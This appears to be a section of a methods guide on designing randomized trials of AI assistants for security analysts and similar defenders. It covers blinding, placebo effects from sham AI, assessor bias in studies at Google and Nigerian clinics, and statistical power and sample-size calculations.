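When a security operations center uses a lottery to decide which teams get a new AI assistant, every team learns the result. Teams that get it may work harder because they expect it to help, while teams still waiting may become discouraged. Either reaction changes the measured uplift, even if the assistant itself has no effect. Drug trials guard against this by blinding, which means not letting people know which arm a participant is in. A trial of an AI assistant can blind some of the people involved, but rarely the participants.

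### Four groups a trial might blind

| Group | Possible bias if they know the arm | Can researchers hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Trying harder, trusting too much or giving up | Rarely |
| Staff who run the sessions | Encouraging one arm more than the other | Sometimes, if software gives the instructions |
| Assessors who score the work | Marking AI-assisted work more kindly or more harshly | Usually, unless the work gives it away |
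| Statisticians who analyse the data | Choosing exclusions that favour the expected result | Usually, by labelling the arms X and Y |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report blinding separately for each group and state where it was impossible. The phrase "blinded trial" is too vague. Blinding only the assessors deals with biased marking, but participants who know their arm may still differ in effort.

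Blinding the statisticians takes very little effort. A colleague replaces the names of the arms with X and Y until the team has settled which data to exclude and how to adjust for experience. The colleague also has to hold back chat records and usage logs, which would identify the treatment arm.

### How knowing the arm moves the result

Paskov and colleagues conclude that blinding participants is often infeasible because analysts who use an assistant know they are using it, whereas patients can take a pill without knowing what is in it.

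The resulting expectancy effects can push the estimate either way. Suppose an assistant really cuts an investigation from 30 minutes to 24. These reactions are invented:

| Reaction | Ordinary tools | With the assistant | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Analysts with the assistant try harder | 30 minutes | 22 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Control analysts are discouraged and slow down | 33 minutes | 24 minutes | 9 minutes |
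| Control analysts set out to beat the AI | 27 minutes | 24 minutes | 3 minutes |

Discouragement can also make people stop early, which reduces both their time and their accuracy. Many novices without Copilot gave up in Microsoft's first trial. The questions may have been too hard for them, but some may have given up because they felt they had been assigned to the worse condition. The guidelines recommend logging active and idle time, which would show when people stopped trying but not why.

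An analyst who expects the assistant to be right may check its output less, and so finish sooner but make more mistakes.

### Experiments with sham AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of belief by telling people that an AI system is helping them when it does nothing. Kosch and colleagues did this with word puzzles in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). In their second experiment, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with no help and 40 while an AI supposedly adjusted the difficulty to their heart rate and facial expressions. They expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI, but they solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it. The published statistics imply a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

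People who expected a larger benefit from the sham AI tended to perform better with it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for an effect of expectations on performance. But they did not randomly assign people to have higher or lower expectations, so something else may have caused both the higher expectations and the better scores.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested a more familiar tool. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which the researchers described in two of three rounds as enhanced by AI. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Speed and accuracy hardly changed, and neither did ratings of workload. In interviews, participants still called the supposedly AI-controlled mouse "smoother" and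 "faster", and none of them suspected a deception.

One experiment did find a change in performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen. Average response time was 604 milliseconds when the screen showed that an AI was active and 611 when it showed that the AI was off. Accuracy was 90.1% and 89.4% respectively. The gain in speed was about 1%, a third of the gain from practice between the first and second halves of the session.

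Belief in the AI may not explain even that 1% gain. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in it, and the gain was no larger among believers than doubters. Perhaps the word "active" on the screen made people slightly more alert.

Kloft and colleagues also told about half the participants that the AI made people perform worse and feel more stressed. These participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, people who had to pass a test on the negative description stayed optimistic about their speed but no longer expected to get more answers right. A modest introduction to a security assistant may therefore do little to lower analysts' expectations unless researchers check that the analysts have understood it.

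Belief may affect judgement more than speed. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of risk-taking in a card game. According to *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, a summary by the Finnish research institute HIIT, 27 players believed an AI-controlled device was helping them track losing cards. Most thought it had helped, and they took greater risks. The researchers had rigged the game so that losing cards almost never appeared, so it can't show how much players would have lost by taking the extra risks. In a SOC, the equivalent would be closing a suspicious alert after too little checking, which a trial could miss if it measured only time.

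Together, these experiments make it unlikely that belief alone produced gains as large as the 35% in Microsoft's novice trial. They are weaker evidence about long investigations, where persistence matters more than in clicking tasks that last a few minutes. They also provide little evidence about discouragement, because in most of them each participant worked both with and without the sham AI, so nobody was left without it throughout.

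### Hiding or equalising the assistant

If the control arm received a sham assistant that gave useless answers, participants would soon become suspicious. Reading those answers would also waste their time and so exaggerate the real assistant's benefit. The guidelines recommend a placeholder interface with the AI features disabled, which gives both arms the same screen layout but does not hide from participants which arm they are in.

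Researchers can hide the use of AI more easily when it works in the background. In one arm of the phishing trial, analysts received the agent's ordering of the emails without learning that AI had produced it. Researchers could do the same with an AI that selects log entries or ranks possible disease outbreaks, but not with advice that analysts have to question and discuss.

Another approach is to give both arms assistants with the same name and interface, but make one stronger. All participants then know they have AI, so their expectations start out equal, though they may diverge if one assistant keeps making obvious mistakes. Researchers can test for this by asking participants partway through which version they think they have. If the two versions are equally likely and participants can't tell them apart, about half the guesses should be right. A much higher rate shows that participants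 have worked out their arm, though perhaps only because the stronger assistant helped them more.

Because the control group in this design uses a weaker assistant, the trial measures only the stronger assistant's benefit over the weaker one, not its benefit over ordinary tools. A trial against the analysts' existing chatbot has the same limitation.

When participants must know which arm they are in, researchers may still be able to reduce disappointment by promising the control group access to the AI after the study, which the guidelines suggest for fairness. Asking all participants beforehand how well they expect to do would show how far expectations differ between the arms, but it would not remove the effect of those expectations.

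### Google's comparison of incident summaries

Blinding the assessors is often the most practical remedy. Researchers remove names and other identifying details, shuffle the work from both arms and give it to people who had no other part in the study. Even then, assessors may be able to infer from the work which method a participant used, as reviewers sometimes could in the Swiss trial of data analysis.

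Concealment can differ between parts of the same project, as it did in a Google study. For *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 of the company's security analysts and selected 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, including phishing, malware and exposed passwords. The task was to write the short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers that closes an investigation.

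In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the records of an incident and chose between two summaries. One was the original, written by a person, and the other was written entirely by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers labelled them A and B in random order, without saying which was which. Analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They found missing details in 35% of the AI summaries and factual errors in 42%.

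This experiment therefore concealed who wrote each summary, but not perfectly. Analysts could guess from the style, and at least one guessed wrong, complaining of "hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written. They also read the incidents in their everyday software, and the paper doesn't mention whether the researchers had removed the original summaries from those records. If not, an analyst could have looked up which summary a person wrote.

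The headline result comes from a later comparison. Analysts had edited AI drafts to produce 75 AI-assisted summaries, and two new analysts each compared all 75 with the original human summaries. They preferred the AI-assisted version in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the original in 17 and rated the two equal in 17. The paper does not report that the researchers hid the authorship or randomised the order for this comparison, so it may not have been blinded.

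Even with perfect blinding, this comparison would not have isolated the effect of AI assistance. The original writers had produced their summaries during real work, perhaps in a hurry, while the AI-assisted writers wrote for a study and had a list of the qualities of a good summary in front of them. The AI-assisted summaries were also longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264, and the raters may have liked the extra detail whatever its source.

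In the same writing sessions, analysts had also written 67 summaries from scratch. These would have been a better control for the two raters to compare with the AI-assisted summaries, because the instructions and setting were the same. Kramer and colleagues used them to compare writing times, which averaged 310 seconds from scratch and 250 with an AI draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Five writers thought that starting from an AI draft gave better summaries, five thought it gave worse ones, and three saw no difference.

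### The same worker before and after AI feedback

Having assessors compare two versions of the same person's work removes differences between authors. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used this method at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. A community health worker examined each patient, drafted a care plan, received a language model's feedback, and then revised the plan or left it unchanged. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which came after the feedback.

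The researchers meant to label the two versions A and B at random, but a software error at first made the unassisted plan always appear as A. A physician might have noticed the pattern, so the researchers based their analysis of the physicians' ratings on the 491 of 660 patient visits that came after they fixed the error.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. The physicians who had examined the patients, and didn't know which plans were assisted, found little or no improvement. Academic physicians who were also blinded, but read only the written notes, rated the assisted plans more favourably. Blinding stops assessors from favouring AI on principle, but they can still favour a plan that merely reads better. In a defender trial, the assessors should know what the attacker did, for instance because the researchers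 staged the attack.

The design has no group that revised its plans without AI, and people often improve their work when they revise it. Suppose a first draft scores 60 points, revision without AI would raise it to 64, and revision with AI feedback raises it to 66. Comparing the drafts would show a gain of 6 points, although the AI added only 2. The health workers also knew that feedback was coming, so they may have written their first drafts less carefully than they would have written a final version.

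Both problems would make AI feedback look more helpful than it is. So they can't explain why the physicians improved so little, but they would cast doubt on a large gain in a similar trial with security analysts. The remedy is to decide at random, after each first draft, whether the analyst gets AI feedback or only a request to check the work again. With or without this change, the trial would not show what happens when people use AI from the start of a case, before they have committed to an explanation.

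### Nuisance or part of the effect

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the effects of participants' expectations. Welsch, who co-led the letter experiment, argues in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies "may have been skewed in favor of AI systems" because they lacked placebo controls. On this view, we can learn little about the software from an estimate that includes participants' enthusiasm, and the estimated effect may shrink once the novelty wears off.

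The argument against blinding is that nobody will deploy a security assistant in secret. Analysts will know they have it, and their confidence or suspicion will affect how they use it. A trial that removed those reactions would measure an effect that no employer will see. Paskov and colleagues treat the choice between these positions as a matter of interpretation that partial blinding can't settle.

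Each position suits a different question, as an invented trial of an AI that sorts alerts in the background can show. The researchers randomly decide both whether the AI sorts the queue and what they tell the analysts:

| Average time per alert | Told that no AI is involved | Told that AI sorts the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No AI sorting | 40 minutes | 39 minutes |
| AI sorting | 34 minutes | 32 minutes |

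Someone who wants to know whether the sorting itself works should use the left-hand column, where the AI saves 6 minutes. A manager who plans to announce the new system should use the 8-minute difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells. Belief alone saves 1 minute. Two of the four groups receive false information, so the researchers would need ethics board approval and would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

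The argument for including the effects of participants' expectations in the estimate applies mainly to the treatment arm. Disappointment in the control arm comes from the trial itself, because analysts at a company that never considered the assistant would not feel they had missed out on it in a random draw. A manager who wants a realistic estimate can therefore tell the treatment arm about the AI as the company would at launch, but should recruit control teams that do not see colleagues using it, and run the trial until the novelty has faded.

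## How many defenders a trial needs

Researchers may learn little from a trial with too few participants, even if it has a suitable control condition, realistic tasks and blinded assessors. Defenders are expensive to recruit, and a trial usually needs more of them when the control arm has better tools. Researchers can use a short formula to estimate the number before they start.

### The sample-size formula

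Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When a trial compares the average scores of two arms of equal size, the number of people it needs in each arm is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² ÷ δ²

- δ (delta) is the smallest difference between the arms that the researchers want to detect.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between people in the same arm.
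- z₁ depends on the threshold for statistical significance. It is 1.96 for the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which a useless assistant would pass by chance in one trial out of 20.
- z₂ depends on the power, and is 0.84 for 80%.

The difference between two averages has a typical chance error, called the standard error, of σ√(2/n). A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true difference were that large, half of all trials would fall below the threshold by chance. If it were another 0.84 standard errors larger, only 20% would. Setting δ equal to the total, 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula. With these usual values, 2(z₁ + z₂)² is about 15.7.

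### Why the Swiss null result does not show equality

In the Swiss trial that compared two ways of analysing data with ChatGPT, Dhokotera and colleagues wanted to detect a difference of 2 points out of 17 and assumed a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives 15.7 × 9 ÷ 4 = 35.3 people per arm, which rounds up to the 36 they planned.

Scores varied more than expected. The standard deviations were 4.6 and 3.8 in the two arms, or about 4.2 combined, so the trial would have needed about 70 people per arm to detect the planned difference of 2 points. Recruitment also fell short. Of the 66 people who registered, 42 were eligible and 31 came on the day. With 15 results per arm, the trial had 80% power only for a difference of about 4.3 points or more, a quarter of the scale. Its chance of detecting a 2-point difference was about 25%.

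*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) advises readers to compare the confidence interval with the smallest difference that would matter. If the interval excludes any worthwhile benefit but not harm, the result is negative. If it excludes both, the result is neutral, meaning that the treatments are practically the same. If it includes both, the result is inconclusive. If the planned 2 points is the smallest difference that matters, the Swiss result is inconclusive, because its interval extends beyond 2 points in both directions. Researchers would need about 77 people per arm to show with 80% power that two equally good methods differ by less than 2 points.

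Tanboga also warns against calculating power from the difference a trial found, which was 0.93 points here. That calculation only restates the p-value. The 25% above instead uses the 2-point difference that the researchers chose in advance.

Power also varies between the outcomes of a single trial. The same 30 people were enough to detect that one group finished seven minutes sooner.

### A better-equipped control needs more people

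Because the formula divides by the square of δ, halving the expected difference quadruples the sample. In the earlier invented example, a new assistant saves much less time over a general chatbot than over ordinary tools. If times per case have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the trial needs these numbers:

| Control arm | Expected saving | Analysts per arm, p < 0.05 | Analysts per arm, p < 0.005 |
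|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 16 minutes | 14 | 24 |
| Current practice, including a chatbot | 6 minutes | 99 | 167 |

The contrast can be even greater for success rates. In another of the earlier examples, an assistant raised the success rate by 20 percentage points compared with a browser but by only 4 compared with ordinary tools. If each analyst attempts one case, a trial needs about 90 analysts per arm to detect the gain over a browser and nearly 2,000 to detect the gain over ordinary tools. Researchers with a small budget therefore have a strong incentive to choose a weak control.

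Good tools may also make analysts' results more uniform. If the standard deviation halved along with the expected difference, the required sample size would stay the same. Researchers would have to check this in a pilot, since good tools could instead widen the gap between analysts who have mastered them and those who haven't.

Contamination also raises the number of defenders a trial needs. If secret AI use in the control arm shrinks a 20-minute saving to 14 minutes, the trial needs about twice as many people.

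### The stricter 0.005 threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. This raises z₁ from 1.96 to 2.81, so a trial with 80% power needs about 1.7 times as many people. With the spread seen in the Swiss trial, the number per arm would rise from 70 to 119.

According to the guidelines, early studies set precedents for the field and inform important decisions, and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. False findings can accumulate across trials. If 110 assistants are tested and only 10 have any effect, trials with 80% power will detect 8 of those 10. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, 5 of the 100 ineffective assistants will also show a significant difference, so 5 of the 13 findings will be false. At a threshold of 0.005, the expected number of false findings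 drops to 0.5, or about 6% of all findings.

This argument depends on how many assistants work. If half of the 110 assistants worked, only about 6% of significant findings would be false even at the usual threshold of 0.05. The case for a threshold of 0.005 is therefore stronger for speculative claims, such as an effect in one subgroup that nobody predicted, than for claims about a product that showed benefits in earlier trials.

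The main objection to the lower threshold is that trials can't find enough people. In Leiden Psychology Blog's *Justify your alpha*, one opponent points out that suitable participants are already hard to find. Leung, Ho and colleagues (2023) calculated in *The impact of lowering the study design significance threshold to 0.005* that, among 125 mid-stage cancer trials, the median trial would have needed 111% more patients and 2.65 more years to recruit them. The increase is larger than 70% probably because many such trials start from a looser threshold than 0.05. That delay would be worse for a trial of AI, since the model would be obsolete before the results came out.

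The guidelines also advise researchers without better information to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the 0.005 threshold, that requires 167 to 296 people per arm, or at least 334 in total. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. If people accepted invitations at the rate they did in Basel (about one in 11), researchers would have to invite about 3,600 field epidemiologists to enroll 334, which is more than most countries have.

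Applying the stricter threshold without enlarging the sample doesn't help much, because a trial with 80% power at 0.05 has only about 50% power at 0.005. It would miss about half of the real effects of the size it was designed to find.

The threshold is more useful for labeling results than for excluding them. The guidelines treat p-values as a continuum and recommend words such as "suggestive" and "strong" in place of "significant". By this standard, the evidence is suggestive for the accuracy gain among security professionals with Copilot (p = 0.04) and for the novices' gain in the reverse-engineering study (p = 0.03). The evidence that analysts miss more attacks when a phishing agent wrongly clears them is strong (p = 0.001). A manager can reasonably act on suggestive evidence when buying a subscription that is easy to cancel.

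### How small trials exaggerate

Small trials often miss real effects, and when they find one they tend to overstate it. Suppose the true difference in the Swiss trial had been 2 points. With 15 people per arm, the measured difference had to be at least 3 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would have overstated the true difference by half or more. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about a quarter of the repetitions would reach significance, and the average difference in those would be about 4 points, twice the true figure.

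The exaggeration grows as power falls. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) calculates it for a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. With 48 people per group, power is 40% and significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 1.58 on average. With 10 per group, power is about 10%, and around 3% of significant results point in the wrong direction. Low power is also common in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates a median power of 13% for the trials it examined. At that power, a significant result would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9.

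An exaggerated result can also lead researchers to make the next trial too small, as Tanboga explains for drugs. If they believed the 4-point estimate and planned a second trial to detect a difference that large, they would calculate that they needed 18 people per arm. Detecting the true difference of 2 points requires 70 per arm. With only 18, the trial would have a power of about 30% and would probably find nothing significant, and readers might conclude that the assistant had stopped working. Researchers can avoid this mistake by planning around the smallest gain that would justify buying the assistant.

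The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. If researchers published every trial, the overestimates and underestimates would balance out. A reader should therefore be more wary of a large gain in a small trial when the company selling the product decides which trials to publish.

### What ten people in a laboratory could show

The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, shows that a very small study can still be useful. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted the three-day task of making harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

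| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. On the confirmed result, which the paper defines as success, the arms differ by one person. No result from this trial could have met the 0.005 threshold. Even if all five people with o1 had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the p-value would have been 0.008.

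The pilot was more informative about how people failed. The researchers recorded each day separately and found that the second day caused most of the trouble. Three of the four control participants who reached it on their first attempt failed there, as did two of the five with o1. In preliminary sessions, volunteers had used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which they found distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to stop these mistaken instructions, but its long answers slowed people down.

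The researchers also learned that their task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most of the control arm could finish it. Experts had made it easier still by helping participants who got stuck. A pilot with ten security analysts could reveal similar problems before researchers recruit 200 people, such as an assistant that invents menu items or test cases that everyone solves without it.

The paper goes further and argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of statistical power because people and settings vary too much. That variation is a good reason to watch participants closely, but differences between people are also why a comparison needs a large sample. One observed session can prove that an assistant sometimes gives a bad instruction, but a manager can't learn from it whether analysts are faster with the assistant on average.

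Pilots also give only a rough estimate of σ. With five people per arm, the true standard deviation could plausibly be almost twice the estimate, in which case the main trial would need nearly four times as many people as planned.

### Getting more from each participant

A crossover design, in which each participant works both with and without the assistant, removes much of the variation between people. A slow analyst is slow in both conditions, so the difference between that analyst's two scores mostly cancels out the slowness. If r is the correlation between a person's two scores, then:

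people in a crossover trial = people in a two-arm trial × (1 − r) ÷ 2

The formula divides by 2 because everyone contributes a score to both conditions. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that the correlation between each person's two scores, r, reduces the number further. When r is 0.5, a crossover needs a quarter as many participants as a parallel-group trial. With the spread seen in the Swiss trial, it would need 35 people instead of 140, four more than took part. If the two tasks had little in common and r were 0.2, it would need 56.

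The main risk of testing each analyst in both conditions is carryover. For example, analysts may reuse the assistant's log searches after losing access to it, which makes the control condition look better than it is. Drug trials can wait for a medicine to leave the body, but a week's break won't make analysts forget a useful search. Researchers should randomise the order of the two conditions and, separately, which case goes with which condition, so that practice and easy cases don't favour one of them. If analysts learn a lot from the assistant, the two-arm design is safer, even though it needs more analysts.

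Setting several tasks per person also helps, but less than the number of tasks suggests. The 167 analysts in the phishing trial each judged 25 emails, making 4,175 judgements. Those judgements don't carry as much information as 4,175 people judging one email each, because a careful analyst tends to be careful throughout. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between one person's results on different tasks, m tasks per person reduce the number of people needed to this share of the original:

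[1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

If ρ is 0.2, giving each analyst five tasks instead of one reduces the number of analysts needed per arm from 99, as in the table above, to 36. Giving each analyst 25 tasks reduces it to 23. The trial would still need at least 20 analysts per arm however many tasks each one did.

Researchers who ignore this correlation and treat every task as a separate person will overstate their evidence. If each person does 25 tasks and ρ is 0.2, a two-arm trial of a useless assistant would show a statistically significant effect about 42% of the time instead of 5%. Researchers can avoid this by averaging each person's results first, or by using a statistical model that accounts for which results came from the same person.

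The same problem arises when a SOC assigns whole teams to receive an assistant, because colleagues share habits and managers. Six teams of ten provide less information than 60 unconnected analysts. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends crossover designs when few groups are available, since each team then serves as its own comparison. However, what analysts learn in one period may still affect their performance in the next.

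Baseline scores can also reduce the number of participants needed. The 2026 guidelines advise researchers to test everyone before random assignment and adjust the final results for that first score. The adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and final scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the sample by a quarter, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. The reduction is smaller than in a crossover, but no participant uses the assistant before working without it, so earlier use can't affect the control results.

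Several small trials can also be combined. Five organisations with 28 analysts each would together reach the 140 people that the Swiss comparison needed. The trials must use similar tasks, models and control conditions. If one trial used a chatbot as the control and another used ordinary tools, their pooled average would not measure the benefit of AI assistance over either. Under the guidelines, researchers should publish the average, standard deviation and number of people for each arm so that others can combine the results.

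Errors in those figures matter more once others reuse them. One table in the Swiss paper gives a standard deviation of 1.20 for the R or Stata group, but the text gives 4.6. The smaller number is probably the standard error. Someone who used the table to pool trials would give this trial more than twice the weight it should have.

Sometimes there are no more people to recruit. In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens (2023) accepts limited resources as a reason for a sample size, and also accepts testing an entire population when it is small enough. A health agency that included all 20 of its outbreak planners would not have to ask whether the sample represented its planners. Chance would still affect the comparison, because in a two-arm trial each planner works in only one condition. The agency should report the smallest difference its trial could reliably detect, so that nobody mistakes a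 null result for proof that the assistant makes no difference.

### Dividing 90 analysts

Suppose researchers can recruit 90 analysts and want to test the new assistant from the invented example. They could compare it only with the existing chatbot, or add an arm with ordinary tools. The table gives the power of each plan, with the same standard deviation of 15 minutes and the usual threshold. The last column is for trials with five tasks per analyst and a correlation of 0.2 between tasks.

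| Ordinary tools / chatbot / new assistant | Power to detect 16 minutes over ordinary tools | Power to detect 6 minutes over the chatbot | The same 6 minutes, with five tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 45 / 45 | Not tested | 48% | 89% |
| 30 / 30 / 30 | 99% | 34% | 73% |
| 20 / 35 / 35 | 97% | 39% | 80% |

If each analyst does one task, none of the plans can reliably show whether the assistant beats the chatbot, which is what the security manager wants to know. Adding a third arm makes that comparison less reliable, although it would easily show the gain over ordinary tools, which a government might want to know. If each analyst does five tasks, a two-arm trial is more than enough for the manager's question. Three arms also become feasible if the ordinary-tools arm is smaller, which it can be because the difference to be detected there is so large.

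A third arm also creates more chances for a false finding. Three arms allow three comparisons, and if none of the tools made any difference, at least one comparison would still appear significant in about 12% of trials. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by three corrects for this but requires about a third more people. Researchers can avoid most of that increase by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as suggestive. If the trial is meant to inform a purchase, the main comparison should be with the chatbot, and the ordinary-tools arm is worth its 20 analysts only if someone will use its results.
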